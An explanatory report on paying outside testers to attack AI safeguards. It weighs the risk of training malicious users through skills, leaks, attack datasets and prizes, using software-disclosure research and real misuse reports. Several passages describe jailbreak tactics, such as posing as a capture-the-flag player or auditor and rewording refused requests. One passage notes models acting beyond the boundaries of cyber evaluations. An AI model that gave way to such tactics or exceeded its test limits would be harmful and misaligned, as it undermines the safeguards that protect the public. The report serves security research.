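# Hiring attackers to test AI systems: the risk of teaching malicious users, and how companies manage it

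## What hiring attackers means, and how it could help the wrong people

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) train their models to refuse some requests, such as a request for help making a weapon, and add filters and monitoring in case the training fails. To find out where these safeguards fail, the companies pay people, many of them outsiders, to attack them. This work is usually called red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. This report calls people who do this to AI systems for pay or a prize testers, and people who attack or misuse AI systems to do harm malicious users. Both groups need much the same knowledge, so a company that pays for testing has to ask whether it is also helping malicious users.

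Valen Tagliabue is one such tester. According to HackAPrompt, a public contest in attacking language models, he came to the work from psychology and won the contest's first edition in 2023. He later won a competition that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, held to test its own filters, and he now attacks models full-time for leading AI developers. HackAPrompt tells his story to advertise the career, so its account calls for some caution. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the Anthropic competition, which was organised in February 2025 with HackerOne, the article's publisher, which runs such programmes for companies. At each of eight levels, contestants had to get Claude to answer a question related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons despite the new filters. The competition drew 339 participants, and four teams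 shared $55,000. Anthropic learned where its filters held and which kinds of attack got through, including role-play and disguised wording.

Testers mostly try attacks and write up the results. IT Brew's *Cybersecurity tester Joey Melo wants to break your AI with a prompt* (2025) profiles Melo, whom the security company Pangea hired after he won a contest. He spends his days attacking models, studying their responses and working out how an attacker could abuse them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that OpenAI's testers usually report in a set format that gives the prompts and the model's responses, the category of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for it. A finding is a weakness that a tester has demonstrated and reported with evidence. It goes to the developer, who decides what to do about it. For example,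 testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators found a category of wording that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

### Four ways to arrange the work

Some hired attackers are the company's own employees. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that staff red teams suit the early stages of a project, when somebody has to work out where outsiders should look, and cases where legal or intellectual-property concerns keep outsiders away.

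Contracted specialists bring knowledge that the developer lacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists independent evaluations of areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which experts try the model on tasks from their field. Experts in these sessions need not try to trick the model. For example, scientists who assessed OpenAI's o1 models looked at how well the models could develop protocols for biological experiments. A company may ask specialists to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal what the testing showed.

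A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report weaknesses that meet stated rules. The company pays for results rather than hours, and it does not choose who looks for weaknesses unless the bounty is invitation-only. It may add a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within the rules.

Public contests have a closing date, set tasks and a ranking, and they can draw hundreds or thousands of people. In practice the categories overlap. Anthropic's February competition paid what HackerOne called bounties, and Melo went from contestant to employee. Still, the company's control over the attacker varies a good deal from one category to another. An employer can interview a candidate and supervise the work, while the organiser of an open contest may know little about most of the people who enter.

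The term "red team" comes from American military simulations during the Cold War, in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Computer security later borrowed the term. Rewarding outsiders for breaking software also predates chatbots. Pwn2Own, a contest in which hackers attack popular software and devices through previously unknown weaknesses, had a 17-year history by 2024, according to IBM's *Q&A with Valentina Palmiotti, aka Chompie* (2024). OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public test at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of attendees signed up to try to make eight language models misbehave. In 2024 Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for methods that defeat its safeguards, according to its *Expanding our model safety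 bug bounty program*. Paid programmes of this kind have continued since.

CSET had a reservation about borrowing the term "red team" from computer security, where it means a group that imitates a real attack on a whole system, which might include stealing the model itself. At DEF CON, participants mostly typed prompts into a chatbot, which some experts consider closer to stress testing.

### Why a jailbreak differs from a software bug

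A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across many harmful requests. For its bounty, Anthropic counted a method as universal if it got the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions. Prompt injection is a related attack in which somebody hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user's interests.

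An ordinary software bug is a mistake in code that a programmer can often correct exactly. One example is SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A carelessly written website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command can make the database run it. Sending the command and the visitor's text separately fixes this, because the database then treats the text as text, whatever it contains.

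Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that prompt injection has no equivalent fix. Developers can train a model to prioritize its real instructions, mark which text is only data, or try to detect attacks. But according to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, all of these impose a division between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. The Record reported that the agency advises treating the danger as a risk that will remain and designing around it, if necessary by limiting what people use the system for.

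That argument concerns prompt injection and applies only partly to jailbreaks, where the harmful request comes from the user and there may be no hidden text to separate out. Jailbreaks are hard to fix because models learn to refuse from examples. A model is likely to refuse a request that resembles those examples, but it may answer one in an unfamiliar form, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. A developer can add the successful attack to the training data or train a filter to catch it. This may also stop close variants, but it doesn't guarantee that the next unfamiliar form will fail. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, which introduced the filters that Tagliabue attacked, Anthropic wrote that researchers had described attacks of this kind more than ten years earlier and that it still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production.

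Attacks can also succeed to different degrees. At a later DEF CON, organisers gave contestants an openly available model called OLMo, together with its model card, a document stating how the model should perform. If the card stated, for instance, that the model refuses at least 95% of a certain kind of toxic question, one bad answer would not disprove it. An analyst at CSET who took part won a small bounty with a single jailbreak on his first attempt, but the higher prizes required evidence of a wider flaw, with hundreds of samples. He won the grand prize with 20 prompts that led the model to give legal advice about documents that did not exist. The result was a new warning on the model card, which may have been the right response but did not change the model.

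A jailbreak that works on one company's model can also work on another's, whereas a software bug normally affects only one program or the programs that share its code. A September 2026 interview, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, covers attacks that worked first on small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter, and then on leading commercial systems. An attacker can therefore practise on their own computer, where no company is watching. Rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same weakness, can also happen on a different model.

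An attack may still be useful to malicious users after a developer has paid for the finding and acted on it, because a variant may work on the same model and the original may work on another developer's model.

### Five routes from testing to misuse

Companies that do this work acknowledge the danger. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red teaming can create information that enables misuse, because exposing a little-known technique can speed up the work of people who want to do harm. They describe this as a possibility and give no example. Red teaming could help malicious users in five ways: through the skills testers take with them, findings that leak or are published, collections of attacks and the tools built from them, access to unguarded models or dangerous answers, and rewards that make attacking attractive.

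Skills are the hardest thing to take back, because testers have to think like adversaries and no contract can make them forget how. Some programmes also coach their testers. Anthropic promised its bounty hunters detailed feedback, and judges at the later DEF CON advised the CSET analyst on improving his entry, though mainly about statistics and the number of examples.

David McCarthy's career shows how similar the two groups' techniques are. For nearly two years he led r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a popular Reddit forum for people who break chatbots' safeguards, until it was banned. He now calls himself an AI red teamer and teaches jailbreaking on Maven, an online course platform. He distinguishes the groups by purpose, describing red teamers as professionals who attack AI in order to fix it and jailbreakers as people who attack it "for reasons too numerous to count". Those reasons could include causing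 harm as well as curiosity and fun. According to its course page, his *AI Jailbreaking for Beginners* is open to complete newcomers as well as AI safety professionals and cybersecurity experts. He can't control what any of them do with the lessons afterwards. A company can act on this risk when it chooses its testers. How much a tester's training adds to the danger depends on what malicious users can already learn elsewhere.

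Findings can escape in several ways. A tester might sell one or show it to friends, a thief might steal the company's records, or a researcher might publish before the developer has acted. The usual precaution is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the system's owner first and publishes only after an agreed time or a fix. Not everyone accepts this arrangement. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a jailbreaker known as Pliny who breaks new models soon after release and posts the technique in a public repository. He also leads a group of 28 security researchers who say they work for defence. He stayed out of Anthropic's competition because the company would not release the data it collected from contestants. He publishes on his own account, so his posts are not evidence that hired testers leak, but they show that some of the most skilled candidates object to secrecy.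 How useful a leak would be to an attacker depends on how quickly the company fixes the finding and whom it allows to read or publish it.

Testing produces many attacks, even without a leak. A single prompt-injection contest received 370,724 submissions from 621 registered participants, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025). HackAPrompt produced more than 600,000 attack prompts, according to AI Engineer, a conference organiser. It has published every submission from one of its later tracks. These are totals of attempts, so they give little indication of how many attacks worked.

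A collection of attacks also grows as companies use it. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts based on the testers' own, which gave it a test it could repeat cheaply. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan, a security company that runs contests, uses contestants' submissions to train an automated attacker called Shade. The same data go into a product that blocks harmful requests. Anyone who obtained such an attacker would need far less skill than the people whose work went into it. Rules on who may reuse the attacks, and for what, directly affect this risk.

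Access is a separate danger, because testers can see harmful material even if nothing leaks. An unguarded model is one with some or all safeguards removed for testing. Developers make them because, early on, they need to know what a model can do before they decide how strongly to protect it. But a tester using one doesn't need a jailbreak to get harmful answers. A successful jailbreak has a similar result on a smaller scale, since a contestant who passed one of Anthropic's levels had, by the rules, obtained an answer that the filters were meant to block. How much that matters depends on the questions the company sets.

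In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations run by two outside partners. Some evaluations of this type deliberately lower the safeguards to measure what a model can do. OpenAI attributed the incidents to the test configurations and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities. The incidents on record here did not involve dishonest testers, and they show that containment can fail even when everyone involved means well. This is a reason to limit what testers, and the models they test, can reach.

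Money might draw in people who would not otherwise have attacked AI systems. Gray Swan's latest contest offers $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*), and HackAPrompt promotes red teaming as the next big career in its field. Yet the pay is often low. Cameron Bettridge, a security engineer at a games company whom Forbes profiled, entered more than 1,000 challenges on Gray Swan's platform in almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 a challenge. He started because he found it funny to watch a model fail, and only later came to think of the work as important. Prize money seems to have been more a reason for him to continue than to start, though the same sum could matter much more to someone on a lower wage.

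The industry was glad to present Bettridge, Melo and Tagliabue. Contestants who learned the methods but won nothing are much harder to follow, and any harm from this route would probably begin among them. The company can influence this risk through the terms of the reward, which determine who may compete, what earns a payment, and whether a tester has more to gain by reporting a weakness than by keeping it.

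## Deciding whether testing does more good than harm

Before a company chooses testers or sets prizes, it has to decide whether to search for weaknesses at all. Malicious users may find them unaided if the company doesn't search, but testers may find weaknesses that nobody else would have found, and some of what they learn may reach people who would misuse it. Computer security researchers have argued about the same choice for more than twenty years, and the most useful figures on it come from software.

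### The case for searching

The usual argument for testing is that malicious users are also looking for weaknesses. A company can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about, and its customers are safe only until someone else finds it. Security specialists use the phrase "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism, for relying on weaknesses to stay hidden.

Some AI researchers have borrowed this argument. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a language model that generates fake news, to study the threat and help people defend against it. The team published the code and, some months later, the full model. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, summarise the team's reasons: malicious actors could easily build such a model themselves, knowledge of an attack helps defenders prepare, and secrecy is not an effective defence.

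These reasons apply in some fields but not in others. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasted open-source software with military defences. Flaws in public code are hard to hide, and news of a flaw prompts programmers to fix it. An army has little to learn from outsiders about its own minefields and good reason not to publish a map of them. A company that hires testers can learn from outsiders without telling the public. It still needs to know whether malicious users would have found a weakness the testers find, and whether it can do anything about it.

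### Rescorla's case against searching

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Eric Rescorla (2005) questioned whether searching for software flaws was worth the effort. He asked readers to imagine a researcher who is the first to discover a flaw in a popular program. If the researcher keeps quiet, attackers may never find it. If the researcher tells the program's maker, the maker releases a fix and an announcement, and attackers learn that the flaw exists. Many users install fixes late, so attackers have months to exploit it.

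Rescorla expressed the choice as an inequality. Let q be the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently. Let S be the cost of attacks while only that attacker and a few associates know about it, and P the cost of attacks after everyone knows. Disclosure brings the cost P. Silence brings S + P, but only with probability q. Disclosure therefore lowers the expected cost only if:

q(S + P) > P

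Suppose the secret attacks would cost a fifth as much as the public ones. Disclosure then pays only if q is above about 83%.

To estimate q, Rescorla looked for signs that searching uses up the supply of flaws. If a program contains a limited number and people keep removing them, reports should become rarer as the program ages. If the supply is almost endless, two people will seldom find the same flaw. Using ICAT, a public database of software vulnerabilities, he found no clear decline in reports for any of the four operating systems he examined. On assumptions that favoured searching, a wider set of 1,391 flaws gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion.

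Rescorla then considered the possibility that attackers eventually find every flaw. Even so, most people would prefer harm later to harm now. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the expected harm from staying silent was 89% of the harm from an attacker finding the flaw today. With a rate of 12%, it was 66%. For disclosure to be worthwhile, an attacker's discovery would have to do at least 12% more harm than a well-meaning researcher's at the lower rate, or 52% more at the higher rate. Rescorla doubted that the gap was so large, because attackers who use a flaw widely soon reveal it. He concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort, and he asked for better data.

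He also limited his argument to the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw, and accepted that research into new kinds might well be worthwhile. His criticism therefore applies much less to a test that reveals an unfamiliar form of AI attack than to a contest that collects another thousand role-play prompts. However, a leak of the unfamiliar attack would also help malicious users more.

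In a footnote to the workshop version, Rescorla conceded that the balance changes if a maker can fix a flaw without disclosing it. AI developers that run models on their own servers can often do this by changing a filter or replacing the model, and customers don't have to install anything. This removes much of P, the largest harm in his argument. Quiet fixes don't work for open-weight models, because old copies stay on other people's computers. A quiet fix may also reveal the flaw. Rescorla mentioned rumours that attackers took software patches apart to discover what they repaired, and a malicious user might similarly notice that a chatbot has begun to refuse something.

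### Replies from Microsoft and OpenBSD

Rescorla's critics focused on his low estimate of how often bugs are rediscovered. On the Bugtraq mailing list, Christopher Cramer (2004) objected to deriving it from the large number of bugs and the small number that people find. In another exchange, Thor Lancelot Simon said that, in his experience, different people tended to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and had received too little study.

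In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) examined the 182 flaws that Microsoft's security bulletins credited to outside reporters between 2002 and 2004. He established that two or three people had independently found each of 14 flaws, or 7.7% of the total. He counted a case only if at least one of the reporters had said, publicly or by email, that the discovery was independent. The true rate was probably higher, because he could see only rediscoveries made while Microsoft was preparing a fix, and Microsoft may not have credited every reporter.

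Ozment also suggested that people find the same flaws because they use similar tools, examine the same security-critical parts of a program, and all look for examples when somebody describes a new kind of flaw. Testers of AI models probably find the same flaws for similar reasons, especially when contest organisers give them all the same target and the same forbidden questions.

Ozment then returned to the question of depletion with Schechter. In *Milk or Wine*, they studied 7.5 years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long given priority to security. They dated each flaw by checking old versions of the source code by hand, which avoided the unreliable dates in Rescorla's database. Of 140 reported flaws, 87 had been present in the first version they studied. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter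 estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws by the end.

This is reasonable evidence that searching can reduce the number of flaws left to find, though slowly. Half of the reported original flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how many people were searching, so some of the decline may reflect waning interest. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, added nine years of data on the Firefox browser, and found that both became less vulnerable with time.

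It is less clear that AI models behave like this. At least 61% of the code in the last OpenBSD version that Ozment and Schechter studied was unchanged from the first, so early repairs remained useful. An AI developer may replace a whole model, and the new one may have weaknesses that the old one lacked. The developer can keep some of the benefit of earlier testing by trying the old attacks on each new model. Otherwise, testing may only find weaknesses as fast as new models introduce them.

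### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how these considerations interact. The model is illustrative, and its figures are invented. Take a single weakness that a tester will find if the company pays for testing:

- q is the chance that a malicious user finds it unaided.
- l is the chance that the tester's finding leaks.
- f is the share of the harm that the company's fix removes.
- H is the harm if a malicious user has the weakness and nobody has fixed it.

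Without testing, the expected harm is qH. With testing, a malicious user can get the weakness by finding it or through a leak. If the two events are independent, the chance of at least one is q + l − ql, where the last term avoids counting twice the cases in which both happen. The fix then removes a share f, so the expected harm is:

(1 − f)(q + l − ql)H

Testing does more good than harm if this is less than qH, which is true when f is greater than l(1 − q) / (q + l − ql).

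Suppose the chance of a leak, l, is 5%, and malicious users have a 30% chance of finding a common weakness on their own. Testing raises the chance that they learn of it to 33.5%. Testing is still worthwhile if the fix removes more than about 10% of the harm the weakness could cause, so even a poor fix is enough.

For a rare weakness, with q at 0.02, testing more than triples the chance that malicious users learn of it, from 0.02 to 0.069. The fix then has to remove about 71% of the harm for testing to do as much good as harm. If the company could cut the chance of a leak to 1%, the required share would fall to about 33%. Secrecy therefore helps most with obscure weaknesses, where testing is also hardest to justify.

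H drops out of the comparison, so a more dangerous weakness does not by itself make testing a better or worse idea, though it does make a wrong estimate more harmful.

The model treats a leak as no worse than an attacker finding the same flaw unaided, although a leaked finding may come with clear instructions. It also leaves out the cost of testing, the damage a clumsy fix can do to legitimate uses, and any harm the same attack does when used on other developers' models.

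Above all, it omits the skills that testers take with them. If those skills cause extra harm K, testing does more good than harm only if it prevents more harm than K. With a fix that removes 80% of the harm, and H the same for both weaknesses, testing prevents 0.233H for the common weakness but only 0.0062H for the rare one. A K too small to matter much for the common weakness could therefore easily cancel the benefit of testing for the rare one.

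### How often people rediscover software flaws

Software studies offer some guidance on q. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined a private collection of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's maker) and measured how often outsiders found and publicised them. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance was less than 1% in the first 90 days and 5.7% within a year, while 40% of the flaws became public over the life of the dataset. Lawfare also cautioned that the dataset was small and possibly not typical.

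Jason Healey of Columbia University told The Intercept in 2017 that RAND's researchers had counted only discoveries that became public. Critics of secret stockpiles worry about discoveries by criminals and foreign governments, who do not announce them. The RAND figures could therefore be well below the true rate of rediscovery.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicate reports among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities from the records of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered only if two different parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original report.

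An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for the two browsers. The researchers had relied on Chrome's own labels for duplicates. Many of those duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. The researchers then checked the records by hand and lowered the figures. A rediscovery rate depends heavily on what researchers count as the same flaw and as a separate finder.

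The table puts these rates into the illustrative model in place of q, with the chance of a leak still at 5%.

| Evidence | Rediscovery rate | Share of harm the fix must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart: private collection, one year | 5.7% | about 45% |
| Ozment: Microsoft flaws, while a fix was under way | 7.7% | about 38% |
| Herr and colleagues: all products | 12.7% | about 26% |
| Herr and colleagues: Android | 21.9% | about 15% |
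| Ablon and Bogart: private collection, whole period | 40% | about 7% |

None of these rates measures q itself. Ozment and Herr's group both counted people who reported flaws to the makers, and they may look in different places from criminals. Herr and colleagues note that different groups do not necessarily seek the same flaws. An intelligence agency can combine several minor flaws into a working attack, while a less capable group may have to wait for one it can use immediately.

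The rates are only a rough guide for AI. Two reports of a software flaw can point to the same line of code, but two jailbreaks with different wording may exploit the same tendency in a model. Rediscovery would therefore look more common under a looser definition of "the same weakness". The value of q is probably higher for simple jailbreaks than for most software flaws, because trying one only requires typing. It may be much lower for an attack that took specialists weeks to develop.

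AI developers could estimate q more directly. When a tester reports a jailbreak, a developer that keeps records of conversations could search the older ones for the same method. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) describes a similar way to trace earlier use of software flaws. It starts from publicly known vulnerabilities, identifies malicious files that exploit them, and searches for those files in reports that antivirus programs had sent from users' computers. Searching conversations would reveal some secret use, which Healey found missing from the RAND study, but it would not cover open-weight models or customers whose conversations the developer does not keep.

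### What happens after an attack becomes known

The damage from a leak depends on how many people use the leaked information. Ashish Arora and colleagues compared publishing software flaws immediately with publishing them after the maker has had time to respond. Ozment reports that they found immediate publication made companies release fixes sooner and made them more likely to release one at all. It also increased attacks on the flaw, possibly from none. The harm from those attacks might outweigh the benefit of putting pressure on companies.

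In earlier work that Rescorla cites, Browne and colleagues found relatively few intrusions while only a description of a flaw was available, and a sharp increase once somebody released a tool for exploiting it. Most attackers apparently could not, or did not bother to, turn a description into a working attack.

With jailbreaks this gap can be very small, because a written finding often includes the prompt itself, which a reader can copy. The value of l is therefore more worrying for a full report than for a general warning that some type of prompt works. But the developer can watch for a leaked prompt and block it within its own service, whereas software makers have to wait for their customers to install a patch. So attack volumes for software are a good reason to keep working prompts secret, but a poor guide to how long a leaked one would stay useful.

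### When knowledge favours attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about publishing AI research rather than private testing, but their framework applies to any finding that might get out. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. They also ask whether defenders already knew, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to put in place everywhere.

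People with moderate skill gain most from a publication, because experts could have made the discovery themselves and people with too little skill can't apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range a "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what a researcher releases. An idea helps people who are nearly expert, while finished code also helps people with little training.

This weakens the claim that malicious users will find everything anyway, which may be true of a government's hackers but not of many petty fraudsters. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging by the most capable attackers and recommend considering the whole population of wrongdoers. In the illustrative model, q would then differ between groups, close to one for some and close to zero for others. Most of the damage from a leak would come from people who could use the finding but would never have made it themselves.

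They also argue that AI research favours attackers more often than research on software flaws does. Software makers can usually produce a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically, but AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals once imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which society would lose a lot by giving up. Detection may not solve the problem either. Grover's developers found that after they filtered out the fake articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many of the new examples.

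Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research increases misuse, on balance, in a significant fraction of cases. A tester's finding is a more favourable case than most of those they had in mind, because it concerns a particular product that its owner can change. Yet if the fix fails and a malicious user obtains a convincing fraud script, the remaining defences are again people's habits and judgement. How well developers' fixes work therefore matters a great deal.

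### Delaying or restricting release instead

The comparison so far assumes that the company will release the model with or without testing. A critic could reply that a company unsure of its safeguards should hold the model back, or give it only to customers it trusts. Then nobody would need to learn how to attack it.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and released the model in stages because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published a copy, partly to show that a malicious actor could do the same, according to Shevlane and Dafoe. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised the delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. He later accepted that they posed dangers but argued that this was a reason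 for more openness.

The copy showed that one company's restraint may not last when others can reproduce its work, but the delay may still have been useful. Two capable students are not typical of the people who might misuse a model, and a restriction that stops only the less capable may still prevent harm. Reproduction is also harder when a model is expensive to train.

The illustrative model can include restriction, assuming it involves no leaks and removes a share r of the harm expected without testing, leaving (1 − r)qH. With a fix that removes half of the harm, testing leaves 0.1675H for the common weakness and 0.0345H for the rare one. For the common weakness, restriction does better than testing only if r is above about 44%. For the rare weakness, even a mild restriction does better, because testing leaves more harm than the 0.02H expected if the company does nothing.

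These calculations leave out what legitimate users lose when they can't use the model, which may be the greatest harm of restricting it. They also treat two measures as alternatives when a company can combine them. If a company delays a release by six months but changes neither the model nor its safeguards, the weakness is still there, although society may have had some time to prepare. Delay is most useful when the company spends the time finding and fixing weaknesses, and a limited release can reduce the harm from those it has missed.

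A company also needs information to decide how long to wait. It can get some of this without hiring attackers, from expert assessments of what the model can do, like those of OpenAI's o1 models. If the model can't give serious help with a weapon, an elaborate search for ways past its safeguards on that subject would teach people to attack for little benefit. If it can, the company has to know how well the safeguards hold, and it probably can't find out unless someone attacks them. So restriction is a real alternative for the most dangerous models and the rarest weaknesses. For a product the company will sell to the public anyway, restriction mostly affects when the testing happens and how many people take part.

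### Whether a company answers for what its testers do later

Suppose somebody learns to jailbreak models in a company's contest and uses the skill a year later to commit fraud. The fraudster is responsible for the fraud. Whether the company shares the blame depends on what it contributed and what it could reasonably have foreseen. (Legal liability is a separate question, and the law differs between countries.)

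Few people would blame a chemistry department if one graduate went on to make illegal drugs, but they would judge it more harshly if it had coached anonymous strangers to make them and offered a prize for the best result. An open contest to attack AI systems can come close to this, especially if the organisers give detailed feedback to people they have not identified. A company that hires a known specialist teaches that person less and has more chance to notice warning signs.

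It also matters who is harmed. Rescorla observed that people who discover flaws can profit from publicity and from selling related services, while their interests may conflict with society's. He described this as a classic negative externality, meaning harm to people outside the transaction. AI testing can produce the same problem, because the company gets a safer product and the tester gets paid, but a later victim may be another developer's customer who had no say in the arrangement. This is a good reason to expect the company to pay for precautions, even if they make testing slower or more expensive.

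Contests might together train a great many people to jailbreak models, even if each company can say that its own contest added only a few hundred to the many who already could. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a similar excuse among researchers, who say that somebody else will soon publish the same result. They recommend asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. By that standard, a company should run an open contest only if it would be content for every developer to run one on the same terms.

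A company is also responsible for a decision not to test. If it releases a model without looking for weaknesses, and someone commits a crime with the model's help by using a weakness that a few competent testers would have found in a week, the company's neglect contributed to the harm. Its responsibility is arguably clearer in that case than for what a tester later does, because it controlled the release but not the tester.

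## Checking where malicious users get their techniques

Whether testing does more good than harm depends partly on how often testers' findings leak and how much harm their skills do later. Studies of software flaws don't supply either figure. Records of real misuse might, but people who cite them can easily run four claims together:

- Criminals use jailbreaks.
- Criminals use jailbreaks that other people have shared or sold.
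- Those jailbreaks came from published research or from contests.
- Those jailbreaks came from hired testers who passed on what they had found.

It takes separate evidence to show that a malicious user used a jailbreak, that he copied it, and that its inventor had worked for an AI company. A fraudster who uses a jailbreak to make a chatbot write a scam may have invented it himself. If he copied it, the inventor may have been a hobbyist who never worked for an AI company.

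### Evidence that criminals use jailbreaks

In November 2025, Google reported that attackers had posed as security researchers, or as students in hacking contests, to get blocked information from its Gemini model. One attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system, and Gemini refused. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a game in which players break into computers set up for the purpose, and Gemini gave information that could help someone exploit the system. Google said the attacker seemed to learn from this and used the same excuse for several weeks. Google's evidence is direct because it could see both the refusal and the later answer.

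But a lot of misuse requires no jailbreak. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It chose these cases because they were notable rather than typical. In one, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, the operators had Claude write and rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news sites. A request to rewrite a news story looks ordinary, so a model may have no reason to refuse it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes people who combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models in one operation. Criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine tasks, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026).

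A company's count of banned malicious accounts is not a count of jailbreaks. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malware. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the rise. The researchers sorted the accounts by what the attackers were doing to their victims, from early reconnaissance to final damage, and not by how the attackers had got past Claude's safeguards or where they had learned to do so.

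### Where people share and sell jailbreaks

Ryan Aliapoulios studied the trade in jailbreaks for Open Measures, a company that tracks fringe online communities. He found that each platform had its own role, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. People discover jailbreaks on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and develop them together on Discord, a chat service. Criminals sell the results on Telegram, a messaging service. People use X mainly for promotion, with links to the other platforms.

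IT Brew gives no number of posts, no dates and no explanation of how Aliapoulios classified them, so it is hard to know how firm the pattern is. He called his description of X "more a subjective interpretation than a data one". No method would completely separate malicious users from everyone else, because jailbreaking a chatbot can be legal and harmless, and readers can seldom tell from a post whether its writer is a criminal, a researcher or somebody having fun. McCarthy's Reddit forum probably had all three kinds of writer.

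Two other sources support parts of the pattern. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, also describes 4chan as a hub for advice on using generative AI to make abusive images. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* counted about 13.6 million posts advertising AI services on Telegram in October 2026, followed by 27,448 on Signal and only small numbers on Discord and 4chan. This fits the idea that people sell techniques on Telegram but find and develop them on Discord and 4chan. However, "AI services" covers much more than jailbreaks. The Telegram figure had also more than doubled since September, and automated posting may account for some of the increase.

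People certainly offer jailbreaks to one another, but it is harder to say how many work. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens reports that researchers at the security company Bitsight found jailbreaks on forums, code repositories, Telegram channels and markets between July 2025 and July 2026. Some prompts dated from 2023, and Stevens recalls that much of the early material was unverified and often failed. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* found offers of jailbreaks for recent versions of Claude on a Telegram channel, but calls the jailbreaks it tracks "alleged". Trend Micro's *Back to the Hype* found that only one of the early criminal chatbots it reviewed resembled a real model trained on malicious data, while the rest looked like scams or unfinished projects.

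Surveys of public channels probably find too many old, weak jailbreaks and too few good ones. Some people keep a new jailbreak private so that AI companies won't fix it before they have used it, according to The Indian Express. A buyer might do the same with a finding stolen from a testing programme, because it would be new and proven to work.

### Trim's tutorial and product

Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, follows one seller from a free lesson to a product. The seller, who calls himself Trim, joined a Russian-language crime forum in March 2026 and posted a guide to getting past Claude's safeguards. (Maor, who works for the security company Cato Networks, dates the post to 13 March. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, gives 31 March.)

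The guide described six methods, including posing as an auditor and resubmitting a refused request in milder terms. Trim also recommended other models in case Claude kept refusing, and told readers where they could pay $4 for an unauthorised API key, the code that lets a program use a company's model. He charged nothing for the guide and said he wanted to earn the forum's trust. Another user confirmed the methods in a detailed technical reply.

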